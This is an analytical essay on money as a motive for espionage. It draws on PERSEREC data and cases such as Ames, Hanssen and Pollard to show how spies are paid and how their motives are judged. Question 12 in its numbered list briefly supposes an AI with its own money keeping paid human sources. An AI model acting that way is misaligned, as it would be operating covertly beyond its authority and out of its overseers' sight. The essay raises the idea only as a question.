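# Money as a Motive for Espionage and the Reliability of Paid Sources

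## How intelligence services pay for secrets

Espionage is the secret collection of information that someone else is trying to protect. States do much of it with satellites and intercepted messages, but intelligence services also get secrets from people who have access to them, often in exchange for money. A source is a person who secretly gives information to a service. The handler is the officer who meets the source, explains what the service wants and hands over the pay. CIA officers call the source an "agent" and the handler a "case officer", although in films "agent" usually means the officer.

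### How a source comes to be paid

Either the intelligence service or the source can propose the deal. Ronald Pelton was a communications specialist who had just resigned from the National Security Agency, the American service that intercepts foreign communications, and he was short of money. According to the FBI's *The Year of the Spy* (2010), he went to the Soviet Embassy in Washington, offered to sell secrets, and supplied classified information for five years. That makes Pelton a walk-in, a person who offers secrets before anyone has approached him. He also looks like a mercenary, a source whose main motive is money. Not all walk-ins are mercenaries, since some act out of revenge or for a cause, and some mercenaries agree to spy only after a lot of persuading.

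Recruitment is slower when the service makes the first move. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, describes the cycle that American officers follow. They spot a person who might meet a need, assess his access and character, develop a relationship, recruit him, train and handle him, and then pass him to another officer or break off contact. The long courtship can help the service later because, as Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* observes, loyalty grows during it.

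Opinion on when to mention money has changed. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, ended its list of recruiting advice with an order in capital letters not to try to buy people. Burkett writes that the order lost much of its force in the Cold War. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997), a study of 139 Americans charged with spying, reports that all intelligence officers learn to introduce money as early as possible.

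In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) found that of 67 Americans who began espionage-related offences in 1990 or later, 60% had volunteered and 40% had been recruited. Family or friends, rather than a foreign service, had brought in two-fifths of the recruits. These figures need some care because Herbig also counts people who leaked secrets or broke export laws, some of whom never dealt with a handler.

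Intelligence services sometimes deal with a source through a middleman. Herbig describes Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman with an office in Beijing, who gathered information for a contact in the Chinese government. One of Kuo's sources was Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, who believed that Taiwan was buying his material. Intelligence officers call this kind of deception a false flag.

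### What the money buys

Documents are the obvious thing for an intelligence service to buy. In the mid-1970s Christopher Boyce, a clerk at the defence contractor TRW, and his childhood friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold the Soviets material that included details of a planned spy satellite. Time's *The KGB*, a 1983 survey of the Soviet intelligence service, put Lee's earnings at more than $60,000 and Boyce's at about $15,000.

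Intelligence services also pay for what sources remember and for their access. David Barnett, a former CIA officer, was struggling to make money exporting antiques when KGB officers approached him in Indonesia. According to Time, they were allegedly willing to pay $100,000 for his story of how the CIA had obtained Soviet military hardware from Indonesian naval officers. In 1977 they pushed him to apply for posts with the congressional intelligence committees and a White House oversight board, but he got none of them. Such a post would have put him in a position to see secrets created after the KGB first paid him.

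Other buyers want a steady supply of reports. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who later returned to work for the military, wrote 30 papers for Kuo's Chinese contact between 1997 and 2008, on topics such as American intentions towards Taiwan.

Services also need people for errands and may never ask them for a secret. The OSS list of useful recruits included couriers, go-betweens and people who would let others use their address for mail. These people may know very little, so whether the packages arrive is a better test of their reliability than what they say.

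### MICE and mixed motives

The traditional explanation of why people spy is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. Charney and Irvin (2016) point out in *The Psychology of Espionage* that money covers greed, but also the need to pay for a relative's medical treatment or a child's education. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, fits the ideology category. She spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and took no salary for it. Compromise usually means blackmail, and Burkett warns that it produces resentful sources who do just enough to avoid punishment. Ego includes vanity, thrill-seeking and an officer's grudge about a missed promotion.

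Writers usually credit the acronym to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979 and published a memoir, *On the Wrong Side*, in 1988. Taylor and Snow name him as the first to describe it, and Charney and Irvin agree that it seems to have appeared first in his book, though they suspect that the idea was already common. The credit looks wrong, because in NBC Nightly News' *Why Do People Become Spies* (1985), which aired three years before the memoir, the reporter John Dancy said that American counterintelligence "had always used" the acronym. Levchenko appeared in the same broadcast, in shadow because of death threats, but he spoke about something else, saying that no profile of a typical spy exists. ChinaFile credits the FBI with inventing the term. Most likely it was American trade slang, and Levchenko's book gave later writers a published source to cite.

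The letters are easy to misuse because motives usually mix. Pyotr Popov, a lieutenant colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began selling secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953 because he needed money to support a wife and a mistress. Burkett argues that Popov also stayed because his handler reminded him of his older brother, and because he believed that the Soviet state had betrayed the Russian peasants. Taylor and Snow think that Jonathan Pollard, who passed US Navy information to Israel, began out of Zionist sympathy and that the pay soon attracted him too. In Herbig's study, most of the people who began spying since 1990 had more than one motive. Calling someone a mercenary is therefore a judgement about which motive mattered most. Charney and Irvin caution that the categories tempt people to leave out behaviour that doesn't fit.

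### The forms of pay

An intelligence service can pay a lump sum for a single deal. In 1985, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer facing bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet Embassy in Washington. He planned to make one sale, asking $50,000 for information about people he suspected of being double agents. After the KGB paid, its officer persuaded Ames that the two of them should work together to keep him safe, and the single sale became ongoing paid work.

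A retainer is regular pay that does not depend on any one report. Pollard's Israeli contacts, for example, promised him $30,000 a year. A retainer pays for the source's availability, even in quiet months. This suits a service that wants a source to stay where he is and not take needless risks to fill a quota.

Under a piece rate, the source earns a fee for each report or document. Fondren received between $800 and $1,500 a paper, so he would have earned between $24,000 and $45,000 for 30 papers over eleven years. The buyer can stop at any time and owes nothing for idle months. But a source who has run out of material still has a reason to deliver something, and some sources make reports up.

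Expense payments cover what the work costs the source, such as travel, but they easily become gifts. Kuo took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for their trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling there. A hidden camera in a rental car also recorded Kuo putting a bundle of folded bills into Bergersen's shirt pocket. An investigator who counted only the cash would miss much of what Bergersen received.

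A bonus is an addition to the agreed pay, in cash or in kind. Services also hold money back for a source to collect later. Taylor and Snow reprint an example of both, a statement of account that the KGB prepared for Ames, dated 1 May 1989 and addressed to "Dear Friend". The KGB had set aside $2,705,000 for him in all. His salary stood at $300,000, he had already received about $1.88 million, and more than $1.5 million remained in his account, $250,000 of it in bonds. The KGB also included photographs of a plot of land on a river bank, which was his to keep and where he could one day build a country house.

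Intelligence services benefit from holding a source's pay for him until later. The service spends little at first, the source has a reason to keep spying, and his colleagues don't see the cash. But the source has to trust that the money is there, because he cannot check. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British service MI6 from 1961 to 1963, had only a promise that they would take care of him if he chose to settle in the West, which he never did. He had no way to make the CIA look after his family, but it did so, using money banked for him and most of the profits from *The Penkovsky Papers*, a book whose publication it had secretly arranged.

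### Goods the buyer cannot check

A student who pays a stranger for what the stranger swears is tomorrow's exam paper can hardly ask the teacher whether it is genuine. If the stranger lets him read it first, he no longer needs to pay.

A service buying secrets often can't tell what it is getting. According to Taylor and Snow, it may be buying a story invented for the sale, a falsehood planted by the other side, or a real and valuable secret. Some material is easier to check than other material. Engineers can test a stolen technical manual against what they know of the machine, but nobody can test a report of what a minister intends to do next spring until spring comes. Reports of that kind are often what a service most wants.

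Buyers' uncertainty about whether stolen secrets were genuine also affected how the United States prosecuted spies. Taylor and Snow explain that before 1978, the government disliked asking ordinary courts for surveillance warrants in espionage cases because it had to show in public that the stolen information mattered. If the foreign buyer still had doubts, this would confirm that the information was genuine. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 moved these requests to a closed court.

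### A bargain no court will enforce

A householder pays a builder in cash, with no paperwork, so that both can dodge tax. If the builder never comes back, the householder cannot sue without explaining the arrangement to a judge. The builder has the same trouble if he finishes the job and the householder refuses to pay.

American law openly denies spies the right to sue for promised pay. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in *Totten, Administrator, v. United States*, an 1876 ruling on a claim by the estate of William Lloyd. The estate said that President Lincoln had hired Lloyd in July 1861 to go behind Confederate lines and report on troops and forts for $200 a month, which would have come to roughly $9,000 by the end of the war. Lloyd had received only his expenses. The justices accepted that a president could make such a contract and lawfully pay for it from a discretionary fund. But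 they ruled that no one could sue over it, because both parties must have understood that the arrangement would stay secret forever, and "the publicity produced by an action would itself be a breach" of the contract. A spy who felt underpaid could rely only on the goodwill of the officials who controlled the fund.

The Court of Claims, which heard the case first, accepted as fact that Lloyd spent the whole war sending information to Lincoln. Years later, the entire claim turned out to be fraudulent, according to Teaching American History's *Totten, Administrator v. United States*.

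The rule still holds. In 2000 a married couple from an unnamed country, who said they had spied for the United States, sued in Seattle over what the New York Times described as a broken promise of lifetime financial support. vLex's *Contracts (Espionage)* recounts that the husband lost his job in 1997 and the CIA refused to help. Two lower courts let the case go ahead. The government argued that even answering the complaint would force it to admit that an espionage relationship existed, and in March 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in its favor. Kramer (2005), in *Federal Bar Council News*, notes that the decision bars every suit that rests on a covert espionage agreement, including the couple's due process claims.

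A service cannot sue a source who takes the money and delivers worthless information, which helps to explain why handlers like a signed receipt. Taylor and Snow say that money and a signature together create "the semblance of a contract". Neither side could enforce it in court, but it may still make the source feel bound. The receipt also gives the handler written proof of the sale, which a nervous source will keep in mind. Otherwise, the deal depends on both sides wanting to do business again.

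Anyone who has to judge a paid source must work around both gaps. The questions run roughly in this order:

1. Was money really the main motive?
2. Does the price make sense beside what other secrets have sold for, and are the source's demands growing?
3. If the source has lasted for years, what has kept him in place, and what could expose him?
4. Does he want respect more than he wants the money?
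5. Are his reports real, or is he inventing them?
6. Could the service be rejecting a genuine seller out of suspicion?
7. When the buyer is a police force, what do pay and leniency do to the informant's word?
8. Is a mercenary easier to control than a believer?
9. How long does bought loyalty last when the seller is a warlord, a tribe or a militia?
10. Is the buyer who he claims to be, or a counterintelligence officer playing the part?
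11. Can investigators trace the payment, even in cryptocurrency?
12. Could an AI with its own money keep human sources on the same terms?

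## Telling whether money was the motive

The US Defense Department set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker. Since 1987 the centre has kept a database of Americans who spied against their own country, and four public studies draw on it. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) covered 117 people, and *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) brought the number to 173, and Herbig's 2017 study brought it to 209.

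### How the coders decide

PERSEREC's coders work from newspapers, biographies, court documents and other open sources, and they don't interview the spies. For each person, they record either a sole motive or two or three motives in order of importance, chosen from a list of seven: money, divided loyalties, disgruntlement (usually a grudge against an employer), ingratiation (a wish to please a lover, a friend or a handler), coercion, thrills, and recognition. The list is more detailed than MICE, which groups grudges, thrills and recognition under ego.

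"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. Wood and Wiskoff had called this category "ideology" and limited it to commitment to a rival system such as communism. Herbig and Wiskoff widened it to include national and ethnic ties, so it now covers people like Robert Kim, a Navy computer specialist who sent documents to a South Korean naval attaché. They also moved the starting date from 1945 to 1947 and left out the atom spies, such as the Rosenbergs. The 1992 figures and the later ones therefore measure slightly different things.

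Herbig relies on evidence from the time of the crime when she can, because spies tend to describe their motives in a flattering way after arrest. Brian Regan, an Air Force intelligence analyst, left unusually good evidence of this kind. Before the FBI arrested him in August 2001, he drafted letters to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi offering satellite intelligence for $13 million. In them he complained that he would get a paltry pension after 20 years of service, while film stars and athletes made millions. He also owed more than $50,000 on his credit cards. Herbig describes his motive as money mixed with disgruntlement. For some spies, the only evidence is what they said in custody, and the coder has to decide how much of it to believe.

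### Money's rise and fall

Wood and Wiskoff found that money had become the major motive by the 1980s. Ten years later, Herbig and Wiskoff identified money as the sole or primary motive for 84 of 150 people (56%), and as a motive of some strength for 104 (69%). The table below uses Herbig's 2017 counts and groups people by when they began to spy.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
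|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money was the sole motive | 29% | 35% | 10% |
| Money was the sole or primary motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Money was a motive of any strength | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Money as a share of all motives recorded | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Divided loyalties were the sole or primary motive | 22% | 18% | 36% |

Money played some part for 37 of the 67 recent offenders, or 55%. The study's executive summary mistakenly gives this proportion as 28%, which is money's share of the 134 motives the coders recorded for those 67 people. The coders recorded about one and a half motives per person in the earliest group and exactly two in the latest. Recording more motives per person lowers money's share, even if just as many people were motivated by it.

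The drop in money as a sole motive, from 35% to 10%, has a similar weakness. Coders assigned a single motive of any kind to only a third of the recent group, compared with almost two-thirds of the earliest group. Recent spies may have had more mixed motives, or more may have been published about them. The best guide to the trend is the figure for money as the sole or primary motive, which counts each person once. It fell from 63% in the 1980s to 37%.

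Part of the 1980s peak came from people who failed at spying. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, the authorities stopped 39 of the 150 people before they passed any information, and three-quarters of these cases happened in the 1980s. Money was a motive for 34 of the 39 (87%), but for only 70 of the 111 who did pass information (63%). The 63% figure is the better starting point for judging a source who is already delivering information.

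The changing mix of military and civilian spies also explains part of the fall in money motives. Money was a motive for 59 of the 73 military spies in the 2002 study and 45 of the 77 civilians. Members of the military made up about half of known spies during the Cold War, but only about a quarter of those who began since 1990. If money had remained as common a motive within each group, this shift would have lowered the overall share of spies with any money motive by about six percentage points. The share actually fell by 23 points after the 1980s, so most of the fall needs another explanation. Herbig suggests that easier travel and communication help people keep up foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs.

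### Why money caught up with divided loyalties

In 2008 the change after the Cold War had looked much more dramatic. Herbig reported then that only 14 of the people who began spying since 1990 had a sole motive, which was divided loyalties for eight of them (57%) and money for one (7%). When primary motives are included, divided loyalties still led clearly, with 17 of 37 people to 10 for money. By 2017 the count was 24 for divided loyalties and 25 for money.

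The coders did not get there by rethinking the Cold War cases, since money's totals for people who began before 1990 are the same in both studies. What changed was the list of names. The 2017 study has 30 more people in the post-1990 group, including Tai Shen Kuo, Gregg Bergersen and James Fondren. The net effect was to add 15 people to money and 7 to divided loyalties. (It is a net effect because the coders also changed at least one older case: the number of people who spied solely from disgruntlement fell from three to two.)

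Thirteen of the 30 had begun spying by July 2007, when the 2008 study's data ended, but the authorities arrested nine of them only after that. So the earlier study described the post-1990 spies who were discovered quickly, and the cases that took longer to discover changed the result.

The definition of espionage widened as well. The 2008 study had added people charged as unregistered foreign agents, and the 2017 study treats leaks, breaches of export control law and economic espionage as further types. Leaks probably lower the share of cases motivated by money and export cases probably raise it, because leakers usually give their secrets away while export cases often involve a sale. Herbig lists the broader definition among the reasons that divided loyalties grew after 1990. It can't have been a strong reason, because divided loyalties had a larger share under the narrower 2008 definition.

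Money and divided loyalties have been about equally common as main motives since 1990. The group has only 67 people, so a difference of one is not meaningful, and a few more arrests could make either motive the more common. The series also stops in 2015, so it does not show whether money has declined further or recovered since then. The Cold War figures could still change, because old cases sometimes come to light decades later. Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer, gave documents to Israel between 1979 and 1985 without taking money, but the FBI did not arrest him until 2008.

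### Spies who never enter the count

The database includes only spies whom the authorities identified and whose cases became public. Until the late 1970s, American officials often preferred to neutralise spies quietly. Herbig and Wiskoff describe a secret 1954 agreement that let the CIA decide whether to refer employees suspected of crimes to the Justice Department. President Ford ended the agreement in 1976, and the Carter administration began to prosecute spies more aggressively. Of the 22 Americans prosecuted for espionage between 1950 and 1965, only five were civilians from the State Department or the intelligence agencies. The database's early coverage of military spies is therefore better than its coverage of CIA officers.

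Spies who want money may also be easier to catch, because they have to collect it and usually want to spend it. Herbig found reports of unexplained affluence for 44 of the 209 people. A believer who refuses pay, as Ana Montes refused a salary from Cuba, leaves no such evidence. If mercenaries are easier to catch, the database overstates how common they are, though nobody can measure by how much.

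### Three men and eight motives

Kuo came to the United States from Taiwan in 1972 on a tennis scholarship. He opened a tennis club, a restaurant and a furniture import business in Louisiana, and later made a living introducing American businessmen to Chinese officials. Herbig ranks his motives as money first, then loyalty to China, then the thrill of balancing his lives as an entrepreneur and a spy.

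Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst who thought he was helping Taiwan, hoped to retire into a well-paid consulting job. Kuo said he was setting up a defence consultancy in Taiwan and would make Bergersen a partner. In court Bergersen denied that he had acted for money and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling, but a hidden-camera video of Kuo paying him makes the denial hard to accept. Herbig puts money first among his motives, followed by a wish to please a generous friend and, perhaps just as important, the recognition that the partnership would bring. Another coder might have counted the partnership under money, since a lucrative job brings both money and status.

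Fondren had recently left the Air Force and was trying to start a consulting business when Kuo offered to pay him for opinion papers. The business never found another client. Herbig gives Fondren's motive as money, "perhaps mixed with recognition".

If the "perhaps" counts as a motive, the three men have eight motives in total, three of which are money. Money was the main motive for each man, but it makes up only 38% of their motives. The 28% figure for the 67 people is low because it is calculated the same way.

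The database leaves out a fourth member of the group, Yu Xin Kang, because she was a Chinese citizen. She carried Kuo's material to Beijing, worked in his furniture store and was his lover. Herbig thinks she acted out of professional duty as a Chinese intelligence officer and emotional dependence on Kuo.

### Debt, spending and pay as evidence

Debt is common among people who spy for money. Herbig and Wiskoff had financial details for 64 of the 84 people whose sole or primary motive was money. Half were in debt, and about a fifth were simply greedy. Richard Miller, an FBI agent with eight children, was struggling to pay his mortgage when he began passing documents to a couple working for the KGB. Ronald Hoffman, a rocket scientist, thought his employer underpaid him, and he made more than $600,000 selling restricted research to Japanese companies.

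But debt is also common among people with security clearances who never spy, so Herbig and Wiskoff warn that financial problems cannot predict espionage on their own. Debt shows that a person had a use for the money. To show that money was the motive, an investigator needs more evidence, such as an offer to sell secrets soon after a financial crisis.

Lavish spending shows that a spy enjoyed the money, but he may have started spying for another reason. About half of the 84 bought things that seemed beyond their means, including new houses and cars. Herbert Boeckenhaupt, an Air Force sergeant who sold code material to the Soviets, favoured Avanti sports cars. Larry Wu-tai Chin, however, appears to have begun working for the Chinese communists as an idealistic student in the 1940s. He later joined the CIA, took payment for its documents and made a fortune by investing it in property. Seventeen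 people in the 2002 study admitted that they had started for other reasons but kept going for the money. Handlers like to introduce money early, so a spy who started out of conviction can soon have as much of it as one who started for pay.

Lack of payment is weak evidence that a spy was not motivated by money. According to Herbig, about two-thirds of spies who began since 1990 received nothing, but in the database as a whole, the authorities stopped half of the unpaid spies before they delivered anything. Only about a quarter of the unpaid acted out of conviction and did not want pay. Of the 11 people in Herbig's 2008 study who had begun since 2000, apparently none received any money, although five had wanted it. What a spy asked for, and when he first asked, is better evidence of his motive than what he received.

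### What the money meant to them

Even a spy who clearly put money first may have wanted it for something other than what it could buy. Herbig reports that the psychiatrist Charney, co-author of *The Psychology of Espionage*, interviewed three convicted spies, Regan and two FBI agents who had spied for Moscow, Earl Pitts and Robert Hanssen. Charney concluded that money is usually the surface motive and that a fear of failure lies beneath it, especially in men. In his view, a man becomes dangerous when his sense of having failed grows intolerable.

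Thompson similarly argues that money can stand for success, status and power. His main example is Aldrich Ames, who told an interviewer after his arrest that he had spied for money, but that he cared less about spending it than about "what it said about me", which was that "Rick Ames was not a failure".

Ames's account of his motive calls for caution because he gave it years after the event, and a convicted spy may well prefer a story about wounded pride to one about greed. His first request, for $50,000, is what a man who simply needed to pay his debts would ask for. Need cannot explain why he kept spying long after he had that money, but greed explains it as well as pride does.

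Regan's letters are stronger evidence for Charney's view because Regan wrote them before he was caught. He asked for roughly 250 times the $50,000 he owed, and he justified the price by comparing himself with film stars and athletes. He seems to have cared about what he was worth, but the letters also sound like ordinary resentment of an employer, which the PERSEREC coders would count as disgruntlement.

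The experts disagree on how to classify the other two men. Charney, drawing on interviews, treats Pitts and Hanssen as spies who wanted money. Herbig and Wiskoff cite Pitts as an example of disgruntlement, because he resented the FBI for moving him to New York, where he could not live comfortably on his pay. They suggest that thrills may explain much of what Hanssen did.

The biggest weakness is that Charney's three men had all been caught, and there is no comparison group. Many people feel like failures, but very few of them sell secrets. Thompson accepts that in some simpler cases, the spy needs money urgently and cannot wait or plan his way out of trouble.

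Still, the two explanations predict different behaviour, which a handler can watch for. A source who only wants to clear his debts should lose interest once he has done so, unless he acquires new ones. One who needs the money as proof of his worth should still care about his price when he is comfortable, and should take a pay cut as an insult.

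## What secrets have sold for, and how demands grow

Most Americans who began spying after 1979 received nothing for it. Herbig's 2017 study has pay figures for 172 of the 209 people it covers. The table groups them by when they began spying, and the amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Total received | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 (35%) | 41 (60%) | 34 (68%) |
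| $50–$999 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| $1,000–$9,999 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| $10,000–$99,999 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| $100,000–$999,999 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| $1 million or more | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| People with known pay | 54 | 68 | 50 |

Of the 94 people who got nothing, the authorities stopped 46 before they could deliver, and 24 did not want pay. Herbig does not explain the other 24. Of the 126 people in the table who were not stopped, 78 (62%) received something, so pay is normal for a source who is already delivering.

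The share of spies who were unpaid rose in the 1980s, probably because the authorities stopped more of them before they passed anything (39%, compared with 9% of the earlier group). The share stopped early fell to 28% after 1990, but the unpaid share rose again, probably because more people were spying mainly out of divided loyalties and many of them did not want money.

Herbig writes that the amounts also fell, but this is mostly because fewer people received anything. Among those who were paid, 71% of the earliest group received at least $10,000, as did 48% of the 1980s group and 75% of the group since 1990. (Her text gives 22 people in the first group and 12 in the last as earning between $10,000 and $100,000, but those numbers combine two rows of her table.) The money did lose value, since American consumer prices rose more than fivefold between 1965 and 2000.

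The million-dollar totals also disappeared. Herbig names four people who reached that level, Larry Wu-tai Chin, John Walker, Clyde Conrad and Aldrich Ames, though part of Chin's fortune may have come from property investments. *Espionage by the Numbers*, an earlier official count by Fischer that ran to 1998, found that totals of $100,000 or more usually built up over long periods. In Herbig's earliest group, 37% spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began since 1990.

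The recent figures will probably change. *The Changing Face*, a Federation of American Scientists notice, quotes the 2008 version of the study, in which 80% of spies since 1990 had been paid nothing. By 2017 the figure had fallen to 68%, probably because the later study added spies who had taken longer to discover, such as James Fondren.

### Five sellers compared

The conversions below are rough and use American consumer prices. Payments to Conrad, a US Army sergeant who built his own spy ring, are left unconverted because Herbig does not date them.

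| Seller | Period | Received | In 2026 dollars | Promised on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Daulton Lee | mid-1970s | over $60,000 | $350,000 | – |
| Clyde Conrad | began before 1980 | at least $1 million | – | – |
| Jonathan Pollard | 1984–1985 | about $42,000, plus a ring and a trip to Paris | $130,000 | $300,000 over ten years |
| Robert Hanssen | 1985–1999 | about $605,000 | $1.6 million | about $800,000 |
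| James Fondren | 1997–2008 | $24,000–$45,000 | $40,000–$80,000 | – |

Press reports often give a higher figure than Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, actually collected. RFE/RL (2001), citing prosecutors, reported that he received $1.4 million in cash and diamonds. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, by Pluta, the FBI agent on the case, lists each payment. Hanssen collected 23 packages of cash, worth $587,000 in all, and three diamonds. He later returned two for cash and kept the third, worth $17,748. The other $800,000 was a balance that the SVR, the KGB's successor in foreign intelligence, told him in 1999 it was holding for him.

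The $800,000 that Hanssen supposedly had in a Moscow bank is doubtful. Pluta dates three deposits there between 1987 and 1989, totaling $200,000. At the 6–7% interest the KGB had promised, they would have grown to about $430,000 at most by 1999. Either the Russians made other deposits or they overstated the balance. Hanssen suspected they had overstated it, and in 2000 he told them that the money was not really put away for him "except in some vague accounting sense". The *Hanssen Detention Proffer* describes $800,000 waiting in Moscow, but prosecutors were trying to persuade a judge that he might flee. Comparisons of what sources were paid should count only money they could spend.

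### What sets the price

A source's access matters most to the price. In October 1985 Hanssen posted original documents to a KGB officer before he had been paid. He pointed out that few people held his combination of clearances and said that the package justified $100,000. He also named three Soviet officers who were working for the Americans, which the KGB could check because Ames had named the same three men that June. The KGB left Hanssen $50,000, the same amount that Ames had asked for his first sale, and Hanssen thanked them without arguing.

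Sellers rarely know what their material is worth to the buyer, and the buyer has no reason to tell them. According to the Director of Central Intelligence's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), the American damage assessment, the Israelis told Pollard to bring his latest Navy earnings statement to a meeting in Paris, where they set his salary at $1,500 a month, about what he took home from the Navy. He gave them thousands of documents and messages, including an estimated 1,500 intelligence summaries. Even counting only the summaries, his salary came to about $20 for each. The price of a single item is poor evidence of its quality. Fondren's papers were also inexpensive, but prosecutors called them thinly disguised rewrites of classified reports.

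Pay did not rise with the number of possible buyers, although competition between them should push prices up. In the 1980s, 66% of American offers and deliveries went to the Soviet Union and its allies. Since 1990, Herbig found, only 13% have gone to Russia and the old Eastern Bloc, while China has become the largest recipient and at least ten other countries have had an offer or two. Spies can't easily seek competing offers, because the FBI watches embassies and every new approach is another chance to get caught. Brian Regan hoped to sell to Iraq, Libya and China. He wanted $13 million, nearly five times what the KGB had set aside for Ames by 1989, and got nothing. Ronald Hoffman did far better with Japanese companies, perhaps because he had several customers and their engineers could test what he sold.

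Money is worth less to a spy because it is dangerous to spend. After his first payment Hanssen wrote that he had little use for more than $100,000, because he could not "spend it, store it or invest it easily" without looking like a drug dealer. He suggested diamonds instead, but these were awkward too, which may be why he returned two of them.

Large payments can also expose a source when the buyer withdraws the money. In 1986 Hanssen worried that the FBI had some way to learn that a particular KGB officer had drawn a large sum for an agent. He had himself pointed the KGB to money as evidence against the three Soviet officers, writing that they had more than they could have skimmed from their own agents' pay and that one of them carried banknotes home sewn into a bag. The Soviets executed two of the three, partly on his information.

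### How Pollard's pay rose

Pollard's pay more than tripled on paper within nine months:

- In November 1984 the Israelis agreed to pay him $1,500 a month.
- In February 1985 they raised this to $2,500, soon after he delivered five suitcases of documents.
- In the summer of 1985 they promised to put $30,000 a year into a Swiss account as well, for ten years. With his salary, that made $5,000 a month.

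If he drew his salary from November 1984 until his arrest a year later, he received about $29,500. He also got about $12,000 for his summer trip, and the Israelis bought a diamond and sapphire ring for his fiancée.

Pollard does not seem to have demanded any of the increases. The Director of Central Intelligence's assessment describes the February raise as the Israelis' own idea, a reward for the quantity and quality of what he brought. The Swiss account came with a plan for him to keep spying for ten years. Pollard said that he objected because he was afraid of being caught. In this version of events, Rafael Eitan, the official in charge, grew angry and told him that the account should settle his worries, then told the handler to add a couple of thousand dollars to Pollard's expenses.

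Only Pollard attested to his own reluctance, and he was not a reliable witness. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Government's Reply to Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum* notes that he gave three versions of an offer to repay the Israelis and fund a teaching post at one of their intelligence schools. He never repaid anything, and he signed the cards for the Swiss account. Still, prosecutors did not mention any demand for more money, though they would have had good reason to if they had found one.

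Pollard's spending grew. Before he began spying, he had bounced a rent cheque and fallen behind on a $4,175 loan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Retrieved 163 U.S. Papers From Israel, Court Memo Says*, prosecutors found that he and his wife together earned $29,000 from their jobs and paid almost $20,000 in cash on their American Express bills. Pollard admitted that he had become addicted to money by the summer of 1985. By his arrest he had spent everything the Israelis gave him. He had come to depend on a raise he had not asked for, so a cut would have hurt him.

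### What a buyer can answer

Unlike a one-time bonus for a good delivery, a raise commits the buyer to paying more every month, whatever the source brings next. The Israelis chose to give Pollard a raise in February 1985, when he had made only the first of the large deliveries he would make every two weeks.

Pollard's handlers were more careful with the Swiss account. He could not withdraw from it without his handler's countersignature, so it gave him no money to spend. They may never have paid anything into it. According to the damage assessment, the FBI arrested him before any money was deposited, although prosecutors had told the court that the account held funds. Hanssen's remark about vague accounting shows how a source can gradually stop believing in deferred pay.

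A buyer can also refuse a source's demands. The KGB paid Hanssen half his opening price and later turned down his request for a Swiss account, but he kept spying for them. Refusal is safest when the source has few other buyers and when more money would endanger him. The Israelis warned Pollard against showy spending but kept giving him more cash.

Someone checking a file can usefully compare the date of each raise with what the source had just delivered and what he had just spent. A raise after an exceptional delivery, like Pollard's in February, fits a buyer rewarding results. If the source demands more while his reports stay the same, his expenses are the more likely cause.

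### Sources who did not ask for more

Hanssen never demands more money in the letters that Pluta quotes, but his cash payments rose from $30,000 in 1987 to $85,000 in 1988 and $171,000 in 1989. He asked instead for a safer form of payment, better communications and an escape plan. Early in 1991 he called a payment of $40,000 "too generous", and the next six payments were between $10,000 and $20,000 each. His remark may not have caused the cut, because a new job had kept him travelling and he was supplying less often. He kept delivering material despite the smaller sums, including 284 pages that July.

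Fondren's fee never went above $1,500 a paper in eleven years, and Herbig records no request for a higher one. But Tai Shen Kuo's Chinese contact wanted more material, and more sensitive material. After Fondren returned to government work in 2001 and regained a Top Secret clearance, some of his papers contained classified information, so he was taking a much bigger risk for the same range of fees.

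## Keeping a paid spy in place for years: Ames and the Walker ring

Aldrich Ames sold CIA secrets to Moscow for almost nine years, and John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold it codes for more than seventeen. Both men started because they were short of money, and the KGB paid them in cash throughout their spying. Official inquiries and a trial later examined the payments in detail, so more is known about how regular pay worked in these cases than in most.

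### From a single sale to regular pay

The fullest public account of Ames's pay is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). When Ames separated from his first wife in 1983, he agreed to pay her $12,600 in instalments and take on $33,350 of credit card and other debts, a total of about $46,000. This was close to the $50,000 he later asked the KGB for. He told the committee's chairman that his situation had not been truly desperate. But he had no house, and he was planning a family with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat whom he married in August 1985.

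On 16 April 1985 Ames left an envelope at the Soviet Embassy for the senior KGB officer. It contained a request for money, a note on two or three suspected double agents, and a page from a CIA directory with his own name highlighted. Ames thought the note was nearly worthless because he believed the KGB already controlled the suspected agents, but it suited a first sale because the KGB could check it immediately. On 15 May a KGB officer gave him a note accepting the price. Two days later he collected the cash from Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat. Ames's superiors had approved his meetings with Chuvakhin because they thought he was assessing the diplomat as a possible source.

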